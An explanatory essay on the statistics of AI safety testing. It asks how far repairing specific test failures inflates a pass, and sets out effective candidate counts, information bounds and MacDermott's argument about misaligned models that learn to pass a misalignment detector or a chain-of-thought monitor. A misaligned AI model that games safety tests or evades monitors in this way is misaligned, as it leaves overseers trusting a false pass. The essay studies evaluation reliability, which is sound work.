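# Counting selection pressure when developers repair specific safety-test failures

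## Selecting a finished model and repairing a failing one

AI companies test their models for safety before release. Each test presents the model with a situation, such as a request for help making a poison or a staged office scene where it could achieve its goal by lying, and a grader decides whether the response is acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports that every major AI laboratory now publishes such results before releasing a new model, and that regulators have begun to base their oversight on them.

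When a model fails a safety test, the developer can set it aside and test another one, or change it until the failure goes away. Both approaches apply selection pressure, because the developer releases a model that passes, and some models that pass are unsafe. Statisticians have a standard allowance for choosing among finished models. There is no agreed allowance for repair, because people disagree about how many models a developer has in effect tried by repairing one until it passes.

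### Choosing among finished models

Suppose a developer has a suite, or fixed collection, of 300 safety tests, called items, drawn at random from the situations in which people will use the model. The developer accepts a failure rate of up to 1% in real use and releases a model only if it passes all 300 items.

A false pass occurs when a model passes the suite although its true failure rate is above the acceptable limit of 1%. A model exactly at that limit passes any one item with probability 0.99 and all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Worse models pass less often, so when a single model is tested, the chance of a false pass is below 5%.

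The number 300 comes from a rule of thumb in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, restates the "rule of three" that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. Under this rule, if none of n patients suffers a complication, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. With 300 patients, or 300 test items, that limit is 1%. Kaur puts the exact requirement at 299 prompts.

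The calculation assumes that the items are independent of one another and representative of use, but real suites are often neither. Their makers tend to write prompts from a modest number of templates, and a model that mishandles one prompt from a template will probably mishandle others from it. Kaur applies the usual correction for clustered samples, which divides the number of prompts by 1.9 when there are ten prompts to a template and a correlation of 0.1 between them. The 300 items then count as about 158 independent ones, and the model at the limit has a chance of passing nearer 20% than 5%, though Kaur warns that this conversion is rough. On representativeness, Kaur compared two well-known suites of harmful prompts with some 9,000 real user queries and found the suites' prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But released models also receive prompts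 from attackers, which the suites may resemble more closely. What follows assumes that the 300 items are independent and representative, because repair causes trouble even then.

Suppose the developer tests twenty finished models, all of them at the limit. Call a model a fixed candidate if its maker built it without knowing how earlier models did on the suite. If the twenty are fixed candidates and independent of one another, the chance that all of them fail is 0.951^20, or about 37%. The chance that the test wrongly passes at least one is therefore about 63%, compared with about 5% for a single model.

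This is the problem of multiple comparisons, in which an error becomes more likely to occur somewhere as the number of chances for it grows. The simplest remedy uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of M events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. For the twenty models the sum is 98%, well above the true 63%, but the bound holds whether or not the events are independent. To keep the total below 5%, the developer holds each model's chance below a twentieth of that, 0.25%, which takes 597 items instead of 299. For a thousand candidates it takes 986. Correcting for selection among finished models takes relatively few extra items because the suite has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

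People often skip the correction even though a method for it exists. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 public leaderboards for language models, where ranking by score rewards luck as well as ability. Correcting for this changed the leader's score by more than a percentage point on 7 of the 14.

### Repairing instead of choosing

The single model from earlier, which fails 1% of the time, will fail about three items on a suite of 300. The developer might read those three failures and train the model to respond acceptably to each. Here, a repair is any change to a model made because of particular failures on the suite, and a version is the model as it stands when the developer runs the suite on it. If the three repairs are item-specific, meaning each removes only the failure the developer saw, the second version passes all 300 items. Its true failure rate is still 1%, minus the tiny share of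 real use that consists of those three situations.

A false pass is almost certain, even though the developer has tested only two versions. Someone who applied the union bound in the ordinary way would double 4.9% and report a risk of at most 9.8%.

The union bound still holds, since it applies to any events, but the 4.9% put into it does not apply to the second version. That figure is the chance that a model built without knowledge of the items will pass them, and the developer built the second version from the first one's failures. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, describe the same cycle in ordinary machine-learning work, in which a developer looks at the current version's errors, sorts them into types, tries a fix and measures again. They point out that a sample size calculated from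 the plain union bound gives no guarantee here, because each version depends on the results of the one before. The theory of adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when earlier results from a dataset guide later questions asked of it, starts from the same observation. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call the correction easy so long as the candidates are known and independent of the test data.

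### The effective number of candidates

We can still express the selection pressure from repair as an effective number of candidates, which is the number of independent fixed candidates that would give the same chance of a false pass as the repair process actually used.

Geneticists do something similar when they test thousands of genetic markers for a link with some trait. Neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so the tests overlap. *Performance of Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms versus Haplotypes for Genome-Wide Association Analysis*, a study of barley, used simulation to find how strict each test had to be to hold the overall error rate at 5%, then calculated how many independent tests would require the same strictness. Testing single markers was equivalent to 1,164 independent tests, and testing blocks of markers was equivalent to 521. Overlap makes the effective number in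 genetics smaller than the nominal one, whereas the effective number for repairs is larger than the nominal one, and the difference can be enormous.

Let p be the true failure rate of the version that the developer ends up with, and n the number of items. A fixed candidate with the same failure rate passes with chance q = (1 − p)^n, and at least one of M such candidates passes with chance 1 − (1 − q)^M. If item-specific repairs always worked, the repaired model would pass with certainty and no finite M could match it. But training does not always take, so let the repair process end in a false pass 95% of the time. Setting the two chances equal gives

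M = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/(1 − p)^n.

(The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, as in the rule of three.) At a failure rate of 1% and with 300 items, M is about 60, so three small repairs are equivalent to selecting from about 60 independent models. At a failure rate of 2%, where the developer repairs about six failures, M is about 1,300. At 10%, with about thirty failures to repair, M is 1.6 × 10^14, far more models than anyone will train. M grows roughly exponentially, nearly tripling with each additional failure repaired.

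The choice of 95% matters little by comparison. If the process had ended in a false pass 99% of the time, the figure would have been 92 instead of 60.

Enlarging the suite could help the developer with twenty finished models, but it doesn't help the developer who repairs failures. If the suite doubles to 600 items, the chance q that a fixed candidate at the limit passes is only 0.24%. But the model now fails about six items instead of three, the developer repairs all six, and the effective number M rises from 60 to about 1,250. The two changes cancel exactly because M is 3/q, so M rises by the same factor by which q falls. No suite is long enough to prevent this if the repairs are item-specific and the developer makes all of them.

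Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model saw four failures and wrote four new versions of the instruction. In the simplest setup, the loop kept the best version if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions reused in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions that had no influence on the rewriting. With 16 questions in the reused set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points above the held-out accuracy. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. The models overfit, meaning they did better on the reused questions than on new ones because the reused questions had shaped them, but here a larger set reduced the overfitting. A likely reason is that a written instruction has little room for patches aimed at single questions.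 Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's many numerical weights, has far more room, so the calculation above is a better guide to the worst that fine-tuning could do than to the effect of editing a few sentences.

The effective number describes a procedure, not a model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which candidate looked best on the data at hand from how well the same search, run afresh, would do on average with new data. The chance of a false pass is a property of the search, so it can't be determined from the selected model alone.

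The equivalent number of candidates also depends on which error is matched. Many statisticians would match the expected gap between a model's score and its true rate. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) shows that for the best of m candidates with normally distributed scores, this gap is at most σ√(2 log m), where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. In the running example, the match can be computed directly. If the repairs lead to a clean pass 95% of the time and otherwise do nothing, the model that fails 1% of the time looks better than it is by 0.95 of a percentage point on average. Picking the best of about 38 fixed candidates gives the same average gap, whereas matching the chance of a false pass took 60. At a failure rate of 10%, the figures are about 10^12 for the average gap and 1.6 × 10^14 for the chance of a false pass. A statement that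 a process is "worth" some number of candidates is therefore incomplete unless it names the error being matched. For a decision about whether to release a model, the chance of a false pass seems the natural choice.

### How far a repair reaches

Every repair considered so far has been of the worst kind. A model that fails 10% of the time, or on about thirty items, might fail them all because it answers harmful requests when the user wraps them in role-play. If the developer teaches it to refuse only those thirty prompts, the effective number is the 1.6 × 10^14 just calculated. The developer could instead find the cause and train the model to treat a request inside a story as it would treat the same request made plainly. If this general repair succeeds completely, the failures disappear from real use as well as from the suite, and the model passes because it is now safe. The result then needs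 no correction, even though the developer has read every failure on the suite and acted on all of them.

Most repairs presumably fall somewhere between. Call the reach of a repair the share of the model's failures outside the suite that it also removes. For the model that starts at 10%, and with every failure on the suite repaired, the reach of the repairs taken together settles everything:

| Reach of the repairs | True failure rate afterwards | Failures left on the suite | Effective number of candidates |
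|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 14 million |
| 70% | 3% | 0 | 28,000 |
| 80% | 2% | 0 | 1,300 |
| 90% | 1% (the limit) | 0 | 60 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0 | none needed: the pass is genuine |

The third column poses a problem because each of these models has a perfect result on the same 300 items, and that result doesn't distinguish the first row from the last. The developer needs to know the reach to judge how much the pass means, and has to learn it from a source other than the suite.

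A developer can try to fix the cause of a failure and still fix only the tested examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on examples closely resembling a blackmail test would probably fix the symptom and leave the underlying problem. A repair can also do harm. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out questions, the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, even though the model had just seen examples of what was going wrong.

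The way the first-run failures group into kinds is one clue to how much repairs could achieve. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with the chance that a system will fail in a way that never came up in testing, which is the chance of failure that remains after a developer has perfectly repaired every observed kind. A classical estimate of this chance, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If the three failures of the 1% model are of three different kinds, the estimate is 3/300, or 1%, which is the failure rate the model started with. Even flawless general repairs would then be expected to achieve very little, because the model's failures are scattered over many rare kinds and the suite caught only three of them. If all three failures are of one kind, the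 estimate is zero, and a general repair might remove nearly all the failures. With only three failures the estimate is very noisy, and it depends on someone sorting them into the right kinds. It also indicates only the most that repairs could achieve, not how close the developer's repairs came to that.

### Four answers

People who have thought about this kind of selection give four answers to how many candidates a repaired model represents.

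The most lenient method counts each tested version as one candidate. This is plausible because much of development amounts to trying things until the score is good, which is far closer to random sampling than to training a model against the test, according to MacDermott (2025) in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Others would count the information that has passed from the suite to the developer. If the transcript, meaning everything the developer learned from the suite over all rounds of testing, fits in k bits, it can have steered the work towards at most 2^k different versions, and that is the number to correct for. A third group thinks that a developer who finds the cause of a failure, repairs it and confirms the result on cases unlike the original has added very little selection, however many failures went into the diagnosis. The strictest group does not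 count at all and holds that an item whose failure guided a repair is no longer a test of the repaired model, so only fresh items can show whether it is safe.

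## The view that each tested version counts as one candidate

The most lenient view counts five candidates for a developer who ran the suite on five versions, however the later versions came about. This count is correct if a separate team runs the tests and tells the developer only whether each version passed, and the developer releases the first version that does. Until a version passes, the developer learns only that every version so far has failed. The developer could therefore have listed in advance which version to build first, which to build if that one fails, and so on, without seeing any test item or response. The versions on that list are fixed candidates, so the union bound covers them just as it covered the twenty finished models. Allowing for ten such versions takes 528 items instead of the 299 needed for one.

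The count is the same whether the developer builds each version from scratch or fine-tunes the last one, as long as the changes aren't based on the particular test items. But most developers learn more than whether a version passed or failed. To extend the count to them, one has to argue that looking at scores and reacting to them is, in practice, not much worse than learning only that a version failed and trying something else.

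### Discarding failures and training against them

MacDermott makes the best-known case for this view in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended, and one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of a hundred models, each from an idea drawn at random, ten are aligned and nine of those pass. Ninety are misaligned, and nine of those pass too. A developer who discards every failure and draws again until a model passes will therefore end up with an aligned model half the time, after training between five and six models on average.

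The developer could instead make the test part of training by adding a penalty for failing it. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get round, meaning that for any misaligned model that fails, there is a misaligned model with very similar weights that passes. Training can then remove the penalty by changing the weights slightly, and probably will. Every model would then pass, and the share of aligned ones would still be 10%. The 50% follows from the set-up by Bayes' rule, but the 10% depends on how training would change the weights, which MacDermott presents as a judgement.

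MacDermott also gives an analogy. Alice wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, so she stops strangers in the street until one can translate a particular sentence. Bob has the same aim and test, but he announces the sentence on a poster, and the first passer-by looks it up.

Repair is a third procedure, like stopping a stranger, hearing a wrong translation, teaching the stranger something and asking again. If the lesson was only that one sentence, we learn nothing about the stranger's French from the second attempt. After a year of classes, though, the stranger may well deserve the money.

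The same figures can be used to work out how often repair must make a misaligned model aligned to do better than discarding. Suppose the developer trains one model and, if it fails, repairs it so that it passes. Repair makes a misaligned model aligned with probability r, and otherwise only makes it pass. Assume it never spoils an aligned model. Out of a hundred models, ten are aligned from the start, nine misaligned ones pass at once, and 81 misaligned ones are repaired, of which 81r become aligned. All hundred pass in the end, and (10 + 81r)% of them are aligned. If r is zero, this is 10%, the same as for training against the test. It reaches 50%, the figure for discarding, when r is about 0.49. Repair therefore does better than discarding if at least half of all repairs make the model aligned, and it takes one full training run where discarding takes five or six. The developer tests at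 most two versions whatever the value of r, so the number of versions doesn't show whether repair does better than discarding.

### When the ideas stand or fall together

The 50% figure also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. One commenter on MacDermott's essay doubted that they do, because alignment may be easy enough that many ideas will work or so hard that almost none will. The reply was that testing still helps wherever some ideas work and others don't.

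Correlation between ideas can make a model that passes much less likely to be aligned. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. On average one idea in ten still works, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes will get an aligned model only 18% of the time, because if no idea works, the attempts continue until a misaligned model passes. If the first pass comes at the sixth attempt, the probability that the model is aligned is below 6%. If the ideas were independent, that probability would be 50% at any attempt. When they are correlated, the number of discarded versions is important evidence about the one that passed, and a developer who leaves it out of the report is hiding that evidence.

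MacDermott accepts that the starting figures may be too generous. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding failures raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Several independent tests would help. Two tests as good as the original would raise the chance of alignment from the original 10% to 90%, though tests written by the same people about the same worries are unlikely to be independent.

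### Whether training and validation are different in kind

As MacDermott acknowledges, developers don't really pick ideas at random. They use the scores of earlier ideas to choose the next one, and they usually want the highest score they can get instead of stopping at a threshold. MacDermott's defence is that trial and error still plays a large part, and that overfitting to validation data, which developers use to compare versions, has been much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

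Another objection in the same discussion goes deeper. It denies that keeping a test out of training leaves the models in some pure state. The ordinary training objective already overlaps with whatever the test measures, perhaps a great deal, and there is nothing special about the amount of overlap a developer happens to start with. On this view one should forget the labels "training" and "validation" and ask what each procedure does to the terms of Bayes' rule:

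odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

In the original example, the prior odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so a model that passes the test has even odds of being aligned. Training against the test pushes the ratio towards 1, because aligned and misaligned models alike learn to pass. But it may also improve the prior odds. A penalty that acts early, while a model is still too weak to fake good behaviour, might shape how the model behaves in general. If the share of aligned models rose from 10% to more than 50%, training on the test would be the better choice, even though passing it would no longer be evidence of alignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later essay about monitors that read a model's written chain of thought, similarly argues that training against a proxy for good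 behaviour can help produce good behaviour. It suggests that current language models, which seem fairly well aligned in some respects, may be a sign of this.

The algebra is right, and it refutes any claim that training against a test must make things worse. It is less useful to a developer who needs to know whether a given model is safe. A developer who only discards failures can keep using previously measured pass rates. Those rates no longer hold after training against the test, and the developer can't use the test to measure new ones because nearly every model passes. The training may still be beneficial, but the evidence for that has to come from another source.

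The objection is also a problem for counting versions. If there is no clean line between training and validation, one round of testing may steer the developer very little, while another may steer the developer as much as a training run would. Anyone who counts each round as one candidate needs some assurance that rounds of the second kind are rare or have small effects.

### Tests that survived years of reuse

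The usual reassurance comes from the history of image classification. By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years improving classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

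Recht and colleagues argue that this drop, which looks like severe overfitting, probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder. A test set made of only the easiest candidate images gave nearly the original ImageNet scores. Later models had also gone through more rounds of tuning, so if reusing the test had inflated scores, progress should have looked smaller on new images. Instead, each point gained on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the models kept almost the same order. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that models older than ImageNet, which can't have overfitted to it, showed a comparable drop. They also warn that anyone who builds a new test set is liable to introduce some systematic difference, which makes this kind of check hard to interpret.

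Kaggle competitions avoid that difficulty because the organisers normally split the test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public score whenever they submit, but the winner is decided by the private score, which is revealed at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Among the competitions scored on plain accuracy, the one with the most submissions had more than 35,000, and its public and private scores still agreed closely. The top tenth of entries seemed to show some overfitting, but typically less than one percentage point.

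Five of the 34 accuracy competitions were exceptions, with larger gaps that Roelofs and colleagues attribute to a non-random split or very little test data. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were also more common than expected, especially among the top entries, although similarities between many of the entries may account for part of the excess.

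*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared language models' scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, with their scores on newly written problems of the same kind. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the GSM8k problems, which suggests that those problems had leaked into the training data and caused at least some of the overfitting.

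Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing by test score directly. They trained 36,000 models, including small language models fine-tuned on three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as its speed. They then compared the version that scored best on the test set with the version they would have picked using separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised scores by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a paraphrase recognition task. Both methods ranked the same model first on every benchmark.

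The effect is small partly because both methods chose the same version in nearly half of the runs on CIFAR-10. Since the thirty trials in a run resemble one another, Fregonara and colleagues think they amount to far fewer than thirty independent evaluations on the test. This evidence suggests that counting each version as a full candidate is stricter than necessary.

But the same experiment also produced evidence against this view. Fregonara and colleagues trained the models on the test items to see how far overfitting could go. On MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset, versions chosen with validation data averaged between 54% and 65% correct, depending on the size of the model. Choosing versions on the test set added between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, whereas training on the test set raised every model to 100%.

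### Why the record transfers poorly to safety repairs

Fine-tuning a model on the prompts it failed is much closer to training on the test set than to picking among thirty settings. Kaggle entrants had an unlabelled copy of the test data and received one score per submission, so they couldn't see which answers were wrong and fix them individually. Fregonara and colleagues caution that their random search doesn't use earlier results, and that tuning by hand, with each change informed by the last score, could overfit more. Developers who repair safety failures tune by hand and can also see the failed responses.

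A common explanation for the mild record is that developers react mainly to new best scores, which reveal little about the test data. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) tested what happens when developers can see scores task by task. On four language-model benchmarks, they built thousands of artificial systems, each of which used a random rule to send every question to one of two existing models. They then combined the rules that had scored well into one final system by majority vote.

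When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the final system was a false winner, first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every system that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, it rose from 1% to 99%. No final system came first on the held-out questions.

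This was a deliberate attack with 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, depending on the benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. A safety team tests far fewer versions and isn't trying to cheat. But scores on five to ten tasks are much less detailed than a list of failed prompts with the model's response to each.

Overfitting to a test also depends on how many answers each item allows. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, attribute part of ImageNet's resistance to overfitting to its thousand categories, because ruling out one wrong label still leaves many others to try. Their best attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries. Arora and Zhang doubt how much this explains about real datasets, since the proof concerns an artificial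 case. Still, a safety item usually has only two outcomes, acceptable and unacceptable, so it lacks whatever protection the extra categories gave ImageNet.

The most serious difference is in what counts as a small error. The reuse studies were about average accuracy, and mostly about whether the better model still came out ahead. An inflation of one percentage point hardly matters for that purpose, but it is as large as the entire limit for a developer who can accept a failure rate of only 1%. The three item-specific repairs in the running example opened a gap of one point, which Roelofs and colleagues would have had good reason to call small. The new test sets of Recht and colleagues could barely have detected it, because the margin of error on each model's accuracy was also about one point.

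## The view that what counts is the information taken from the tests

A developer who reads the three prompts that a version failed learns far more about the test suite than one who is told only that the version failed, even though each has tested one version. Researchers in adaptive data analysis therefore count the information the developer has received rather than the number of versions tested. Nobody can fit a model to test items without knowing something about them, so limiting what the developer knows also limits how misleading a pass can be.

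### From bits to candidates

Dwork and colleagues turn this idea into a number. Imagine that before anyone draws the 300 items, the developer writes a table. It has a row for every transcript that testing could produce, and next to each transcript stands the model that the developer would build after seeing it. If every transcript fits in k bits, the table has at most 2^k rows. The models in it are all fixed candidates, because the table existed before the items did, and the model that the developer eventually releases must be one of them. Applying the union bound to the whole table gives

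P(false pass) ≤ 2^k × (1 − p)^n,

where p is the highest acceptable failure rate and n the number of items.

The bound holds however the developer gets from transcripts to models, even if the developer is trying to cheat. But it requires the transcript to be complete. If the developer also wrote the suite, or has colleagues who remember which prompts gave the last model trouble, that knowledge belongs in the transcript too. Arora and Zhang make a similar point about public benchmarks, where each published model passes some information about the test set to later models that borrow from it.

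### What the running example costs

To keep the chance of a false pass below 5% when the limit is 1%, the released model must pass

n ≥ (ln 20 + k ln 2) / 0.01005

items without a single failure. Each bit therefore costs about 69 more items.

| What the developer learns before the final pass | Possible transcripts | Bits | Items the released model must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 299 |
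| Which of up to 20 versions passed first | 20 | 4.3 | 597 |
| How many of 300 items the first version failed | 301 | 8.2 | 866 |
| Which 3 of 300 items it failed | 4.5 million | 22 | 1,822 |
| 1,000 bits of text from the failed items | 2^1000 | 1,000 | about 69,000 |

The second row matches the ordinary count for twenty finished models, so the two views agree there. They differ once the developer learns anything about particular items. Arora and Zhang estimate that technical English carries about one bit per character, so 1,000 bits is roughly three 55-word prompts, without the model's responses.

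The fourth row understates the problem. The same 1% model would fail about 18 items on a suite of 1,822, and listing those 18 takes 142 bits, which requires a suite of some 10,100 items. The model would fail about a hundred items on a suite that large. The required size grows between five and six times as fast as the suite, so the developer can never make the suite large enough, just as in the earlier calculation for item-specific repairs.

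The count does support a weaker claim. Suppose the developer learned only which three items failed and made three repairs, and the repaired model then passed all 300 items. The developer can be 95% confident that the repaired model's failure rate is at most 5.9%. But the first run, with its three failures, supported a limit of about 2.6% for the unrepaired model. Unless the developer assumes that the repairs did no harm, the evidence about the repaired model is weaker than the evidence about the unrepaired one.

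The transcript count is also much too high, even in this example, where the repairs are as narrow as possible. It allows for 4.5 million candidates, but the three repairs were equivalent to only about 60 fixed candidates. The union bound adds up the chances of passing for 4.5 million differently patched models as if they all passed on separate occasions, although they tend to pass together. For example, they all pass if the suite happens to contain nothing that the original model gets wrong.

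### Retiring the items that the developer has read

A developer who retires the failed prompts and counts only passes on the rest doesn't have to count the text of the failures. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, considers procedures that pick out k of the n items and use only those. The items picked reveal at most log₂ C(n, k) bits about the remaining ones, however long the items are, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the three failed prompts had been fixed in advance, the other 297 would still be a fresh test of the repaired model, even though the repair depends on the text of those three. The developer's only advantage comes from which three the first run singled out, and that counts as 22 bits.

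This gives the developer a reason to read as few failures as possible. The model with the role-play weakness fails 10% of the time, or about 300 items on a suite of 3,000. Suppose a colleague shows the developer only three of these failures, and after the repair the model passes all of the other 2,997 items. There were about 4.5 billion ways to choose the three, or 32 bits, so a clean pass on the rest supports a limit of 0.84% on the failure rate. This is within the 1% limit, even though the suite guided the repair. Telling the developer the total number of failures as well would have added almost 12 bits and raised the limit to 1.1%.

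Pick-To-Learn, a training method by Paccagnan and colleagues, works in much the same way. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the method tests a model on a whole dataset, adds the item with the largest error to a small training set, trains on that set, and repeats until the model makes no errors on the items outside it. A statistical guarantee then applies to the final model, and it is strong if the method needed few items. This repair loop has a valid correction for selection because it uses the dataset only in these steps, whereas a human developer might also look through the prompts that the model passed, or change the repair after a bad score.

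### Why the number of rounds is a poor guide

The best-known results in this field concern scores rather than clean passes. Suppose a developer tests t models on N items. If the developer chose all the models in advance, the largest gap between a model's score and its true rate is of order √(log t / N). If each result can influence the next model, Smith shows that the gap can reach order √(t/N). For 1,000 models, the second figure is about twelve times the first. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) express this in terms of sample size in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. When each question is answered with an ordinary average, the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of adaptive questions, but only with the logarithm of the number of fixed ones.

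A simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* illustrates how such errors build up. Dwork and colleagues generated examples with 10,000 numerical attributes and a label of plus or minus one, unrelated to any of them. A simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on 10,000 training examples and again on 10,000 held-out ones. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation had the same sign in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out examples because the analyst had selected attributes that happened to correlate slightly with the label in those examples.

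Both rates follow from counting bits. Arora and Zhang cite a standard result that a model describable in k bits has a gap of at most about √(k/N). Naming one of t fixed models takes log₂ t bits, which gives the smaller rate. If a developer instead learns a few bits in each of t rounds, k is proportional to t, which gives the larger rate.

Smith also describes a case where two rounds are enough to ruin a test set. The first question has an answer with so many decimal places that its last digits encode the entire dataset. The analyst can then ask a second question whose answer is perfect on the dataset and worthless elsewhere. The case is artificial, as Smith says, because real scores don't work like that. But a list of failed prompts reveals test items word for word, so it is more like the long decimal than an ordinary score. The amount of information revealed may also explain why Allouah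 and Duchi found so much more overfitting when they gave scores task by task.

### Average information

Russo and Zou use mutual information, which measures on average how much the developer's choice of model reveals about the noise in the scores. They prove that

bias ≤ σ√(2I),

where the bias is the average gap between the chosen model's score and its true rate, σ is a measure of the spread of a single score, and I is the mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a score on n pass-or-fail items, σ is at most 1/(2√n).

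The bound is too loose to be directly useful here. Knowing which 3 of 300 items failed provides up to 22 bits, or 15.3 nats, of information. The bound then allows a bias of 16 percentage points, while the actual bias in the running example is about one point. To bring the bound down to one point, the developer would have to learn less than a tenth of a bit or use about 77,000 items. The transcript count needed only 1,822 items for the same 22 bits because it covers the special case of a clean pass, where a single failure is enough to reject the model.

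Mutual information is also a poor basis for controlling false passes because it is an average. A process that usually leaks nothing but occasionally leaks the whole suite can have low mutual information and still end in a false pass every time the leak occurs. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses max-information, which is based on the largest factor by which the developer's choice could change the probability of any particular suite. After k bits of max-information, dividing the significance level by 2^k is a valid correction. One bit can raise a 4.9% chance of a false pass to at most 9.8%. If we know only that the mutual information is one bit, the corresponding formula in Smith's survey gives an upper limit of 46%.

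Russo and Zou's framework is more helpful for working out which information matters. Only information about the scores counts, and a developer can learn a great deal from a suite without learning much about the scores. In Russo and Zou's example, a biologist picks the biomarker that varies most and then reports its average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, their variance carries no information about their average, so the choice creates no bias even though it depends heavily on the data.

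Their other example is an analyst who looks at a plot that could reveal every data point but takes away only the number of clusters. If nearly any sample from the same source would have shown the same number, the analyst has learned almost nothing about this particular sample. The model with the role-play weakness is similar. Nearly any 300 items would have included many role-play failures, so the diagnosis "role-play" reveals very little about these 300, even if the developer read thousands of bits of text to reach it.

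This view is probably the best reason to think the transcript count overstates the selection pressure. But it depends on what the developer would have concluded from a different test suite, and on whether the developer used only the diagnosis or also wrote training examples that resemble the test prompts. We can't settle either question from the transcript.

### Describing the repaired model to Rip van Winkle

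Arora and Zhang measure the product of the work instead of everything the developer read along the way. Their method is named after Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years. They imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was made, fell asleep then and has just woken up. The description length of a model is the smallest number of bits that would let this referee reproduce the claimed result. The description need not include the model's millions of weights. The referee will train from different random starting weights and end up with different final ones, so a recipe that works for most random starts is enough.

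Because the referee knows nothing about the test set, the possible descriptions play the same part as the transcripts in the table. If a model with a k-bit description has measured error p̂ on N items, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error is at most p*, where

p* = p̂ + √(2 ln 2 · p*(1 − p*) · (k + log₂(C/δ)) / N)

and C is the longest description allowed.

Arora and Zhang apply this to ResNet-152, an image classifier that had a measured error of 4.49% on 50,000 ImageNet images, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five. They fit the instructions for producing it into 426 bits. About 100 of these bits describe batch normalisation, which was invented after the test set was made, and 86 describe the main sequence of layers. The resulting upper bound on the true error is 7.39%.

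The figure of 426 bits assumes that the referee already knows AlexNet, an earlier classifier that may have been developed independently of the test set. Without that assumption, the description grows to 729 bits and the bound to 8.49%. Counting ten bits per English word instead of one per character raises them to 1,032 bits and 9.49%. The bound is fairly stable because ImageNet is large. On a suite of 300 items, a clean pass by a model with a 426-bit description would rule out only failure rates above about 64%.

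Now apply the method to the two repairs of the role-play weakness. For the one that covers only the thirty failed prompts, the referee needs the text of those prompts, perhaps 10,000 bits. For the general one, a short recipe is enough: "treat requests inside stories like plain requests". That is 49 characters, or about 49 bits, and a clean pass on some 3,700 items would be enough to support the 1% limit. (The allowance for not having fixed the description's length in advance adds several hundred more.)

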